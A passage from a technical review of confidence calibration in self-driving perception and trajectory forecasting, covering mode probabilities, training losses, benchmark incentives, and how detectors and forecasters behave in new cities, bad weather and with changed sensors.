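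A label change does the most harm when the tracker matches detections only to tracks of the same class, because it then starts a new track and discards the estimated velocity. If the woman is walking towards the road at 1.5 metres per second, a new track with zero velocity would place her 4.5 metres behind her true position after three seconds.

Bayes' rule cannot correct wrong labels that persist with high confidence. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that the most likely class changed during observation for 2.1% of road users in a large Lyft dataset. In one case, the software labelled a pedestrian waiting to cross beside the car as a car. Taking the majority label over half a second fixed only 1–3% of the changes. The most likely class had an average probability above 90%. If a track gives "pedestrian"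 a probability of 0.999 and two successive frames each give "car" 0.99, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of "pedestrian" to 0.09. Those two frames may contain nearly the same misleading image, but the formula treats them as independent evidence.

### Passing the uncertainty to the forecaster

Ivanovic and colleagues also gave a forecaster the full class probabilities at each step instead of one label. On recordings from Tokyo, where the class scores were less certain, the average error of the most likely path three seconds ahead was 1.35 metres with full probabilities and 1.41 metres with only the top label. An established forecaster, Trajectron++, had an error of 1.52 metres, so most of the improvement over it came from other changes to the model. Full probabilities made practically no difference on the Lyft data, where the scores were almost always near 0 or 1.

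For positions, the tracker can pass on its covariance, which should also reflect doubt about which detection belongs to the track. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) includes this doubt by using the law of total variance, which adds the candidates' average variance to the variance between their positions. Suppose a pedestrian's track has a 70% probability of matching a detection at 10 metres and a 30% probability of matching one at 12 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The combined estimate is 10.6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.96 metres. This uncertainty is realistic, but the estimate lies between the two detections, where the pedestrian probably isn't.

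Adding the covariance to the forecaster's inputs may not make its forecasts wider. In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that training for likelihood alone encourages overconfidence, because an infinitely narrow prediction at the true position gets the best score on any one example. This explanation is incomplete, because over many examples the likelihood loss favours a spread that matches the errors, as it does for boxes. Overfitting may also contribute. They add a second loss term that measures the distance between the forecast and a Gaussian with the tracker's covariance, centred on the true future position.

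They tested this on nuScenes with a real lidar detector and tracker. The table shows how often vehicles were within one, two and three standard deviations of the position forecast three seconds earlier.

| Training loss | Within 1σ (ideal 39%) | Within 2σ (ideal 86%) | Within 3σ (ideal 99%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (Trajectron++) | 4% | 15% | 21% | 3.66 m |
| Distance to the Gaussian | 66% | 87% | 95% | 3.13 m |
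| Both | 36% | 55% | 67% | 3.09 m |

The combined loss greatly reduced overconfidence, but a third of vehicles were still outside a region that should contain 99% of them. Using the distance alone gave better coverage at two and three standard deviations but a much worse likelihood, and some forecasts drifted out of the lane or across pavements.

The covariances in this test also barely reflected the detector's uncertainty. They came from AB3DMOT, and Oleksiienko and Iosifidis explain that this tracker by default uses the same measurement noise for every detection. The new loss pulls the forecast's spread towards the tracker's covariance, so if repeated detection errors made that covariance too small, the forecasts would again be too narrow.

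## Probabilities attached to forecast trajectories

A car approaching a junction may go straight on or turn right, and its track up to that point can look the same in both cases. A forecaster that outputs a single path and learns to minimise its average error tends to predict something in between, which may run over the corner of the pavement. Most forecasters therefore output several paths, or modes, with a probability for each. Sun, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, write the forecast as a weighted sum:

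$$P(y)=\sum_k s_k\,P_k(y)$$

The probability $s_k$ is an estimate of how likely path $k$ is, and the distribution $P_k$ is an estimate of how far the road user may stray from that path. One estimate can be accurate even if the other is not.

### Where the paths come from

A *mixture density network* outputs all the parts of this formula directly, usually with a Gaussian around each path. It learns by maximising the likelihood of the recorded future. Other designs start from *anchors*, which are preset endpoints or typical paths that the network scores and adjusts. Many recent forecasters instead use learned *queries*, as query-based detectors do, and turn each into one path and one score.

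Generative samplers start from random noise and refine it into a plausible path. Most produce one path per run, so probabilities have to be estimated by counting paths. If 30 of 100 paths turn right, the estimated probability of a right turn is 0.3. Rare futures take many runs to capture, and with only 20 runs, a future with a true probability of 0.02 is missing from the output about two times in three. *TrajFlow* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated runs by generating 64 paths at once, each with its own score.

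### Training only the nearest path

Each recording contains only one future, so training a forecaster to predict several paths requires a rule for handling the other predicted paths. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) compares several such rules on 240 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix. The table gives the average position error six seconds ahead. For forecasters with several paths, this is the error of the best path among those with a probability of at least 0.2, which gives them more than one attempt.

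| Training method | Paths | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | 1 | 4.14 m |
| Average error, weighted by probability | 3 | 4.13 m |
| Mixture likelihood | 3 | 3.31 m |
| Nearest path only | 3 | 2.31 m |

The weighted average failed because a network can always lower it by moving probability to whichever path has the smallest expected error. It ends up with one useful path and two idle ones. The method in the last row, often called winner-takes-all, finds the path $m^*$ nearest to the recorded one and uses the loss

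$$L=-\log p_{m^*}+\alpha\,\text{distance}(\text{path}_{m^*},\text{recorded path})$$

Only the nearest path moves towards the recording, so different paths come to represent different behaviours. The first term raises the probability of the nearest path and lowers the probabilities of the others.

*Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes what winner-takes-all training converges to if it works perfectly. With squared distance, each path settles at the average of the futures that lie nearer to it than to any other path. The paths alone do not show how common those futures are. When training includes a probability term, each path's probability becomes the chance that the future will fall nearest to that path, so it depends on where the other paths are.

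Suppose a car goes straight with a probability of 0.6 and turns with a probability of 0.4. A forecaster with one path for each should output those two numbers. If it has three "straight" paths at different speeds, each the closest match in a third of the straight cases, it should output 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. All four numbers are correct, but software that uses only the most probable path will plan for a turn, although the car is more likely to go straight. When Cui and colleagues added a fourth path, their network split "straight" into a fast and a slow version.

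Near-duplicates also make the probabilities harder to learn. If two paths differ by a few centimetres, training treats one as correct and the other as wrong because of tiny details in the recording. When Zhou and colleagues stopped penalizing other paths that also matched the recording, the mean average precision (mAP) of a conventional query-based forecaster on Waymo's data rose from 40.5% to 41.0%.

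The definition of "nearest" matters too. Early in a turn, a car may still be closer in metres to the "straight" path, so Cui and colleagues also tried matching by the angle of the endpoint as seen from the car. They concluded that this improved forecasts for turns, but their results support that only with three paths. With two or four, errors rose for both left and right turns, in some cases only slightly.

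### Does 0.6 mean 60%?

Mode probabilities are calibrated if paths given a probability of 0.6 match the outcome 60% of the time. An evaluator has to choose what counts as a match. The table shows invented results under two matching rules for a forecaster that predicts two paths, "turn" and "go straight", for each of 1,000 cars at junctions.

| Probability of "turn" | Cars | "Turn" was the nearer path | Car also ended within 2 m of it |
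|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 (10%) | 30 (5%) |
| 0.3 | 300 | 120 (40%) | 75 (25%) |
| 0.6 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 35 (35%) |

The average gap between stated and observed probability, weighted by the number of cars, is 0.04 under the nearest-path rule and 0.07 under the 2-metre rule. The middle row changes from underconfident under the nearest-path rule to overconfident under the 2-metre rule. The rows for "go straight" would mirror these under the nearest-path rule but not under the 2-metre rule, because a car can end up far from both paths.

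A 2-metre limit has a precedent in *Foresight in Motion* (2025), which counts a forecast as a miss if no path ends within 2 metres of the true endpoint. But if the forecaster also gives a spread around each path, this limit penalises it for deviations that the spread may already describe. The nearest-path rule avoids this problem, but it always counts one path as a match, even if the driver makes a U-turn that no path covers.

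A third option is to define the event by behaviour, such as whether one driver yields to another. *IMPACT* estimates probabilities for yielding, overtaking and other behaviours, using automatically generated labels for the Waymo and Argoverse recordings. A planner could use such a probability without adding up the probabilities of several similar paths. However, the probability's calibration would be measured against the labelling program's definition of yielding.

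### The spread around a path

For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the share of outcomes within $k$ standard deviations of the predicted position should be

$$1-e^{-k^2/2}$$

If the real errors are twice as large as the forecaster states, its 95% region contains only 53% of outcomes.

Errors in a maneuver's probability and in the coverage of the region around its path multiply. Suppose a forecaster gives a turn a 60% probability and draws a 95% region around the path, which implies a 57% chance that the car will turn and stay inside the region. If the real chance of turning is 50% and the region contains 53% of turning cars, the chance of both is about 26%.

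When paths overlap, an evaluator who measures each error from the nearest path will find smaller errors than the Gaussians predict, so a correct spread will look too wide. Evaluators can avoid this by testing regions of the whole mixture, but then they cannot tell whether a failure comes from the probabilities or the spreads.

Researchers disagree about whether likelihood training produces the right spread. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) argues that it often does not, because one part of the loss favours small covariances and another favours large ones, so a network may learn covariances that are too small or too large. The paper proposes a loss that pools the squared normalised errors of all pedestrians at a time step and penalises any difference between their distribution and the one a correct Gaussian would give. A second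 term keeps the predicted positions accurate. The paper reports significantly more reliable confidence regions on pedestrian recordings and better results for a planner that used them. However, because the loss pools errors across the group, overestimated uncertainty for some pedestrians can still offset underestimated uncertainty for others.

Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *DD-MDN*, that a forecaster trained mainly on likelihood should calibrate itself, because likelihood is a proper scoring rule. This is right in principle if the network has enough data and the real errors follow the distribution the model assumes.

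DD-MDN predicts a mixture of Gaussians for each future time step, drops low-weight components, and links the rest into paths. The paper compares stated confidence levels with observed frequencies, using a reliability score in which 100% is perfect.

| Pedestrian dataset | Two accuracy-focused forecasters | DD-MDN |
|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | 84.4% and 85.9% | 91.8% |
| SDD | 83.4% and 87.6% | 94.3% |
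| inD | 85.8% and 89.2% | 98.3% |

The accuracy-focused forecasters tended to be overconfident. For those that output no density, Hetzel and colleagues estimated one by smoothing 10,000 samples, so some of the measured overconfidence may depend on the smoothing.

Likelihood training seems to account for most of DD-MDN's reliability. On three larger datasets, replacing its diffusion-based network with a simple one lowered the average score by only 0.4 to 3.5 points, although the worst-case score fell by up to 6.3. Despite the additional data, DD-MDN scored slightly lower on the full SDD recordings (93.6%) than on the smaller standard split, and Hetzel and colleagues suspect that they stopped training too early. The model can also be underconfident in crowds.

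These scores test the regions at each time step, not the confidence that DD-MDN attaches to a whole path. That confidence measures how dense the forecast is along the path compared with random samples from the same forecast. If a pedestrian is equally likely to go left or right, and the left and right paths are equally tightly clustered, the central path of each cluster gets a confidence close to 1. A planner that read this confidence as a probability would treat both paths as nearly certain, although the pedestrian has only a 50% chance of going each way.

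### What the large driving datasets reveal

Direct checks of mode probabilities are rare. Cui and colleagues checked their three-path forecaster by grouping paths by predicted probability and counting how often the paths in each group were the nearest to the one actually driven. The observed frequencies were close to the predicted probabilities. But their recordings are private and the network dates from 2018. About 95% of the test cases also went roughly straight, so a pooled curve could look good even if the probabilities for turns were poor. The conformal test by Long and colleagues showed that results for turns can differ greatly from the average.

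Researchers mostly report mAP and Brier-minFDE on Waymo Open Motion and Argoverse 2. *TrajFlow* and *Mode-as-Sequence* describe their scores as calibrated, but neither compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. *TrajFlow* supports its claim with examples and with mAP, which depends only on the order of the scores.

The Argoverse 2 results allow a limited check of the forecast probabilities. Subtracting minFDE from Brier-minFDE gives the average probability penalty, $(1-p)^2$. The table shows this penalty for results that Zhou and colleagues list. ModeSeq is their own forecaster, and the two MTR entries combine several models.

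| Forecaster | Brier-minFDE | minFDE | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 1.98 | 1.44 | 0.54 |
| MTR++ | 1.88 | 1.37 | 0.51 |
| QCNet | 1.91 | 1.29 | 0.62 |
| ModeSeq | 1.87 | 1.26 | 0.61 |

Giving each of the six paths a probability of one-sixth would yield a penalty of 0.69, and ModeSeq and QCNet do only modestly better. They may still be well calibrated. If several of the paths differ mainly in speed, nobody can predict which will end up nearest to the truth, and nearly equal probabilities are correct. MTR++ gives its nearest path more probability, but that path is further from the truth than theirs.

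The clearest measurement on nuScenes comes from the test described in the previous section, in which Ivanovic and colleagues found that the spread of the forecasts was overconfident. Those forecasts used the output of a real tracker, but benchmarks usually assume perfect tracks, as Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) note in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*. Forecasts that are well calibrated on a benchmark might therefore be less well calibrated in a car.

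### Teaching a forecaster to rank its paths

One group of remedies trains the order of the scores. *TrajFlow* sorts its paths by distance from the recorded future and gives each a ranking score $r$. It then maximises the probability of that order under the Plackett–Luce model, which picks paths one at a time:

$$P(\text{order})=\prod_{k}\frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

If three paths have ranking scores of 2, 1 and 0, from nearest to furthest, the nearest is ranked first with probability 0.67. The next is then ranked second with probability 0.73, so the probability of the correct order is 0.49.

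In a test that used a fifth of the training data, this loss raised mAP on Waymo from 36.04% to 36.95%. *TrajFlow* applies the loss to separate ranking scores, because applying it to the model's output confidence scores made results worse. The loss can therefore affect the confidence scores only through shared layers. The target order also favours near-duplicates. If the vehicle turned right, a second, almost identical right-turn path ranks above going straight, even if going straight was nearly as likely beforehand.

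*Mode-as-Sequence* deals with duplicates more directly. It generates paths one after another, each depending on those before it. During training, it treats the earliest path that comes close enough to the recorded future as correct, even if a later one is closer. If none is close enough, it uses the closest. Another loss term pushes the score of the correct path at least 0.1 above the scores of paths that do not match.

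If the earliest matching path is chosen instead of the nearest, the ideal score for the third path is roughly the chance that it will match and the first two will not. A duplicate of an earlier path should therefore score near zero instead of taking half its probability. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, switching from the nearest match to the earliest raised mAP from 40.9% to 42.0% and lowered the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6%, but increased the endpoint error of the best path by about 4 centimetres. A version that outputs only three paths had an mAP of 44.8%, slightly above QCNet with six.

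The scores may still be far from probabilities. Zhou and colleagues do not require them to sum to one and argue that their order is enough for planning. That may hold for a planner that follows the likeliest path, but not for one that multiplies each path's probability by the harm it could cause. They also train the scores with *focal loss*, which reduces the weight of examples that the network already gets right. When the true probability is 0.02, the common form of this loss, with an exponent of 2 and no class weights, is lowest at a score of about 0.19. This distortion preserves the order of the scores, so mAP would not reveal it.

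Temperature scaling can correct these scores after training, but it applies the same temperature to every forecast. Suppose a forecaster is overconfident about common manoeuvres and engineers choose a temperature of 2 to correct this. With two paths, a probability of 0.02 then becomes 0.125, even if 0.02 was accurate. *CCTR* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a second network to choose a temperature for each forecast from its context and history. It also adds a training term that aligns the predicted variance with the actual error. It reports improvements of 11–22% in calibration and 17–46% in motion planning, which is some of the best evidence that forecast calibration affects driving.

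### What leaderboards reward

Best-of-six scores such as minFDE do not use the probabilities. mAP does, but it counts only the highest-scoring match for each road user as correct and any other matches as false positives. This gives developers a reason to delete near-duplicate trajectories before submitting their forecasts.

Deleting duplicate paths also removes their probability. Suppose five similar "straight" paths have probability 0.12 each and a single "turn" path has 0.40. Duplicate suppression keeps only one straight path, with 0.12. Rescaling the two remaining paths to sum to one gives "straight" 0.23 and "turn" 0.77, although the original probability of going straight was 0.60. Adding the deleted probabilities to the remaining straight path would prevent this. *TrajFlow* instead reduces the problem by suppressing duplicates during training as well, before identifying which path was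 correct.

Combining several models for a leaderboard causes a similar problem. If one of three models gives a turn a probability of 0.3 and the other two omit it, averaging yields 0.1 and keeping the highest score yields 0.3. On Waymo's test set, an ensemble raised ModeSeq's mAP from 44.5% to 46.7%, but it also raised the endpoint error of the best path from 1.08 to 1.18 metres. A car that runs a single model will not have the ensemble scores behind the higher ranking.

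Most benchmarks also score each road user separately, and multiplying these separate probabilities doesn't reliably give the probability of a joint outcome. If two cars reach a narrow gap and each has a 50% chance of going first, multiplication gives a 25% chance that both go at once, although drivers almost always avoid this. Waymo's interaction benchmark instead requires joint futures, and the parallel version of *Mode-as-Sequence* gives each one a single score. Its mAP on that benchmark was 40.6% for vehicles, 30.3% for pedestrians and 17.5% for cyclists, so its ranking was weakest for cyclists, who are among the road users most likely to be badly hurt in a collision.

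### The path with a probability of 0.02

Suppose a planner treats hitting a pedestrian as 1,000 times worse than an unnecessary stop, and the car will hit her if she steps out unless it stops. The planner should then stop whenever the probability that she steps out is above 0.001, so it should stop if the forecast is 0.02 but not if the forecast is zero. Yet if the true probability is 0.02, forecasting zero worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004 and adds at most 0.02 to the calibration error.

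The dangerous path may not be among the six. If 98% of pedestrians on a pavement keep walking, at various speeds, and the other 2% step into the road and end up 5 metres from the nearest forecast, adding a path for the 2% would reduce the average error by 0.10 metres. Adding a second path for the walkers that brought the forecast 0.3 metres closer for each of them would reduce it by 0.29 metres, so nearest-path training and best-of-six scoring would both favour the extra walking path. When somebody did step out, the nearest-path rule would count this as a match for one of the walking paths, so a calibration curve could still look perfect. If the forecaster does include the dangerous path, with a probability of 2%, a filter such as the 0.15 cut-off in Autoware's SIMPL module will delete it.

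More recordings help to check such small probabilities, but only on average. With 100,000 independent scenes in which the forecast was 0.02, an evaluator could measure the overall rate to within about 0.001. That rate could still combine 90,000 ordinary scenes with a true probability of 0.01 and 10,000 scenes outside schools with a true probability of 0.11. A forecast of 0.02 may also mean either that people in this situation seldom step out or that the training data contained hardly any situations like it. *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction* (2024) distinguishes inherently unpredictable behaviour from rare cases for which developers should collect more data.

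## What happens to confidence in new cities, bad weather and with other sensors

When a detector moves from sunny streets into a snowstorm, it can stay accurate, or its confidence can fall as much as its accuracy, so that the planner leaves more room. Suppose 90% of its boxes are correct on familiar streets and 60% in the snow. If its average confidence also falls from 90% to 60%, it is still calibrated on average. If confidence falls only to 80%, the planner will rely on many wrong boxes. In either case, objects the detector misses have no confidence score.

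Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provided the main early evidence that confidence does not fall far enough in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image classifiers on two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortions got stronger. The table shows the median calibration error across distortions and the level exceeded by the worst quarter of them.

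| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images improved calibration much less on distorted images than on clean ones. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, it made calibration under shift worse than no correction. Ensembles performed best under shift. However, the image classifiers label one object per photograph, so these tests do not cover missed or misplaced objects.

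### New cities

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) published 600,000 scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars in six places. Each scene has five seconds of past motion and five seconds to predict. They trained two kinds of motion forecaster on dry-weather scenes from Moscow, then tested them on other dry Moscow scenes and on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, which included rain and snow.

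An ensemble of five networks had an average error of 1.03 metres in Moscow and 1.30 metres in the new cities, with each path weighted by its confidence. The error at the end of its best path rose from 1.64 to 2.28 metres. Its uncertainty barely distinguished scenes in the new cities from those in Moscow, with an AUROC of only 52%. On a second set of new places, the AUROC was 49%, although the average error was 12% higher than in Moscow.

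The same uncertainty was much better at ranking errors. The retention curve used here replaces forecasts with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain. The average error on this curve was 0.26 metres, against 0.54 when forecasts were replaced in random order. A single network did nearly as well relative to its own errors, with 0.29 metres against 0.58 in random order.

These two results are compatible because an unclear junction is hard to forecast in any city, so it gets high uncertainty in Moscow too. Malinin and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity hides the effect of the shift. Their results on a separate task, predicting air temperature, support this explanation, since total uncertainty had an AUROC of 66% while a measure of disagreement between the models reached 80%. On the driving scenes, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, reached 71% with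 a score designed to detect shift.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) also found larger errors when a forecaster was tested in a different city from the one it was trained in. The forecaster assigns probabilities to 415 preset paths. On Boston traffic, the average error of its most likely path was 4.27 metres after training in Boston and 4.97 metres after training in Singapore. On Singapore traffic, it was 4.28 metres after training in Singapore and 4.48 metres after training in Boston.

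The typical probability that the forecaster gave the correct path in Boston fell from about 4.1% to 2.9% when its training data came from Singapore. This drop alone does not show whether the forecaster was overconfident, because a calibrated forecaster that spread its probabilities more widely would also give the correct path a lower probability. The comparison does not include calibration error.

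Forecasts that are wrong in a new city may look ordinary. Traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, so a model trained on Boston data might predict a smooth turn into the lane that a Boston driver would use. A monitor that checks for jagged or physically impossible paths would not flag this forecast. A model that projects constant speed and heading avoids this kind of mistake, and in the test by Long and colleagues its errors were almost the same in both cities.

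Planners trained jointly with perception also do worse in a new city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained one such planner, SparseDrive, on data from Boston. Its planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The share of plans that would have led to a collision rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts.

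*RoCA* (2025) reports a path error of 0.54 metres for SparseDrive after the same move, which is lower than the other paper's figure for Boston. The two evaluations evidently differ, so only comparisons within each paper are reliable. Neither path error nor collision rate measures whether the planner became less confident.

### Detectors that may reject an image

Oksuz and colleagues tested whether a detector can identify when it should not be used. Their "self-aware" detectors must either reject a whole image or output boxes with calibrated scores. The software averages one minus the score over the three most confident boxes, and rejects the image if this average is above a threshold.

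Choosing the threshold normally requires unfamiliar images, but Oksuz and colleagues made substitutes by blanking out every labelled object in their validation images, leaving the detector nothing to find. They trained two detectors on nuImages, a set of street photographs, and tested them on 45,000 images from BDD100K and on copies of those images with simulated faults such as fog, blur and noise. Each fault was applied at three strengths, and detectors were not penalised for rejecting images at the highest strength.

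The table gives the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which counts false, missed and badly placed boxes, and the location-aware calibration error (LaECE).

| Test images | LRP, Faster R-CNN | LRP, ATSS | LaECE, Faster R-CNN | LaECE, ATSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuImages | 54.3% | 53.2% | – | – |
| BDD100K | 73.1% | 71.5% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| BDD100K with simulated faults | 83.0% | 81.5% | 7.2% | 6.8% |

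The detectors became much less accurate on the faulty images, yet their calibration error fell, probably because they mostly failed by missing objects. On the unaltered BDD100K images, Faster R-CNN missed 58% of objects even when a very loose overlap counted as a detection, while only 13% of its boxes were false (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Confidence scores can therefore be fairly accurate for the boxes a detector outputs even when it misses most road users.

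A simple linear correction fitted on nuImages cut Faster R-CNN's calibration error on BDD100K from 26.5% to 9.8%. Recalibration can therefore carry over to a new dataset, at least for the boxes the detector outputs.

Rejecting images worked well in the test that Oksuz and colleagues designed. The harmonic mean of the shares of images correctly accepted and correctly rejected was 91% for Faster R-CNN and 86% for ATSS. But the images to be rejected contained none of the types of road user in the training data. They included photographs of plants, animals and house numbers. A car is more likely to encounter an ordinary street where the detector misses someone. If three nearby cars score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, the image's uncertainty is 0.07 even if the detector misses a child behind them. The rule might also reject an empty road, because it resembles the blanked-out images used to set the threshold.

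### Night, rain, snow and fog

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used images of real weather instead of simulated faults. They trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of street images recorded in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Accuracy fell most at night. The table shows four of the five detectors.

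| Detector | mAP, clear | mAP, night | Calibration error, clear | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60% | 26% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| YOLO11m | 68% | 32% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 56% | 28% | 20.2% | 28.4% | 25.6% |
| DETR | 28% | 10% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 57.9% |

YOLO's calibration error fell slightly while its accuracy more than halved. Mahin and colleagues take the low error as a sign of reliable confidence. But Oksuz and colleagues confirmed that worthless boxes with very low scores can reduce this error, so YOLO may still be overconfident in its other boxes.

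YOLO11m's results for people suggest that it also failed mainly by missing them. On clear images, 75% of its person boxes were correct and it found 55% of the people. At night, 74% of the boxes were correct but it found only 36% of the people. Both measures depend on the score cut-off. A planner that checked only the quality of the boxes would detect almost no change.

Faster R-CNN appears to have the opposite fault, because the share of its car boxes that were correct fell from 48% on clear images to 26% in rain and 18% at night. Much of this fall occurred because the clear images contain about 11 cars each and the others only four or five. The published figures imply that the detector output roughly ten false cars per image in both clear weather and rain, and 13 at night. The correct share therefore fell in rain because there were fewer real cars to detect, while the number of false ones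 stayed about the same. Its confidence was still wrong for those streets, but emptier roads could explain much of the error even if rain had no effect on the camera.

The clear and bad-weather images also come from different places and cameras. For three of the five detectors, accuracy in fog was no lower than on the clear images, but this probably doesn't mean that fog is harmless. The average accuracy at night depends heavily on rare classes, because half of it comes from 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m's accuracy fell by 78% for buses and 91% for trucks, but by 22% for cars and 35% for people.

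Taylor and colleagues compared day and night more cleanly by using BDD100K for both. They set the score cut-off of a YOLOv8x detector, trained on everyday photographs, so that it missed 20% of objects on clear days. With the same cut-off at night, it missed between 28% and 36%, and the car would have no direct sign that the miss rate had risen.

Lowering the cut-off brought misses at night back to 20%, but the detector then output between 43 and 117 false boxes per image, more than a planner could brake for. Many of the missed objects did have a box, but its score was very low and dozens of other boxes had similar scores. Misses in fog were easier to reduce. On a separate set of recorded images, 25% of objects in fog were missed when four kinds of weather shared one cut-off. Using a separate cut-off for each kind kept misses below 20%, with at most 6.2 false boxes per image.

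### Simulated weather and real weather

Unlike recorded weather, simulated faults let researchers compare the same street with and without snow. The number of cars, the camera and the labels stay the same, which avoids the problem of emptier streets that complicates Mahin and colleagues' results. In Beemelmanns and colleagues' paired tests, calibration error rose by about half for both a camera and a lidar detector.

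Adding fog to a photograph changes only its appearance. In real rain, the road also reflects headlights, umbrellas cover faces, and drivers may leave larger gaps between cars. Simulated fog is often equally thick everywhere instead of patchy like real fog.

Simulated and real fog images also differ in their labels. Simulated images keep the labels drawn on the clear originals, so a test may count a miss for a pedestrian whom nobody could see through the added fog, which can overstate the number of avoidable misses. Annotators working on real fog images may leave out such a pedestrian, so the test would not count the miss and can understate the number of people the car fails to see.

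There is a little evidence that simulated fog resembles real fog in ways that matter to a detector. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which training on simulated fog raised average precision for cars in real fog from 30.5% to 35.3%, but the test had only 33 images. Simulated faults seem suitable for checking which conditions affect a detector and for comparing methods, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a detector will be confidently wrong on a foggy road. They also leave out the other changes that a new place brings. In Oksuz and colleagues' test, moving Faster R-CNN to another dataset raised its LRP error by 19 percentage points, and the simulated faults added only ten more.

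### Missing, moved and replaced sensors

Losing a camera can harm a planner more than changing datasets. *Lagrange* (2026) tested two existing planners on nuScenes with one camera feed removed and, separately, on Waymo recordings without further training.

| Planner | Collisions, nuScenes | With image noise | With one camera missing | On Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.31% | 0.89% | 1.45% | 1.24% |
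| SparseDrive | 0.28% | 1.12% | 2.30% | 1.15% |

The move to Waymo is partly a change of sensors, since its cars carry different cameras in different positions. *Lagrange* attributes some of the loss to planners overfitting to the optics of the training cameras.

The car's diagnostics can easily detect a camera that sends no images, even if the network's uncertainty does not rise. A camera that has moved slightly is harder to detect. Suppose the software estimates a pedestrian's distance from how far below the horizon her feet appear. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, feet 40 metres away are 2.1 degrees below the horizon. If the camera tilts by half a degree and the software still uses the old angle, it will place her at 32 or 52 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. The image is as sharp as before, so her class score should not fall. The variance predicted by a head trained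 with the camera in its original position would probably not rise either.

A replacement lidar could make predicted variances either too large or too small. The number of points on an object falls with roughly the square of its distance. With half as many laser beams, a pedestrian at 40 metres would have about as many points as one at 57 metres did with the original sensor. A network that has learned to predict higher variance for objects with fewer points would probably do so here, as it should. The extra points from a denser lidar, however, might lower the predicted variance even if their unfamiliar pattern made the box less accurate.

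### Larger and pretrained models

Making a network larger does not necessarily keep it calibrated. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their ordinary and dropout networks, neither accuracy nor calibration improved under medium or strong distortion. In Mahin and colleagues' tests, YOLOv8n kept an average of 73% of its clear-weather accuracy across the four conditions, and the larger YOLOv8m kept 75%.

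Pretraining on broad data may help more. *Lagrange*'s own planner, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, had a collision rate of 0.45% on Waymo after training on nuScenes, less than half that of either older planner. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites work by the company Wayve in which large pretrained models could drive in new cities without further training if the cities were similar enough to the training data. It also cites a study in which leading forecasting models trained on large datasets still struggled in new cities. These results concern accuracy and driving, but a model can drive better in a new city and still be overconfident about its mistakes.

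Vision-language models do not guarantee good driving in new places either. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) used them to help train a driving policy in one simulated town, then tested the policy in four others. The policy completed an average of 5.8% of its routes there, compared with 14.3% for the best alternative. Its crashes happened at an average of 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for the alternatives. The paper credits its training method with teaching the policy about risk, but a policy that simply drove more slowly in unfamiliar towns could produce the same figures.

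## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while driving

A network's confidence may barely fall in a new city or at night, so engineers can add a separate monitor that raises an alarm when something seems wrong. A car on the road has no labels to check the network's output against, so the monitor relies on indirect signs. It can compare the network's internal activity with activity recorded on the training data, reconstruct the camera image and measure how far the result differs from the original, or check earlier forecasts against where road users actually went.

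Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman's survey of monitors for driving perception, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, also covers systems that look for disagreements, for instance between a detector and a tracker. These systems work only if enough of the outputs are correct to reveal the wrong ones.

### Turning activations into a score

Many monitors score a detector's internal features, also called activations. The *Mahalanobis distance* is the normalised distance that trackers use, measured here from a new input's activations $z$ to the nearest class centre $\mu_c$ in the training data, with a covariance $\Sigma$ estimated from the same data:

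$$s=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

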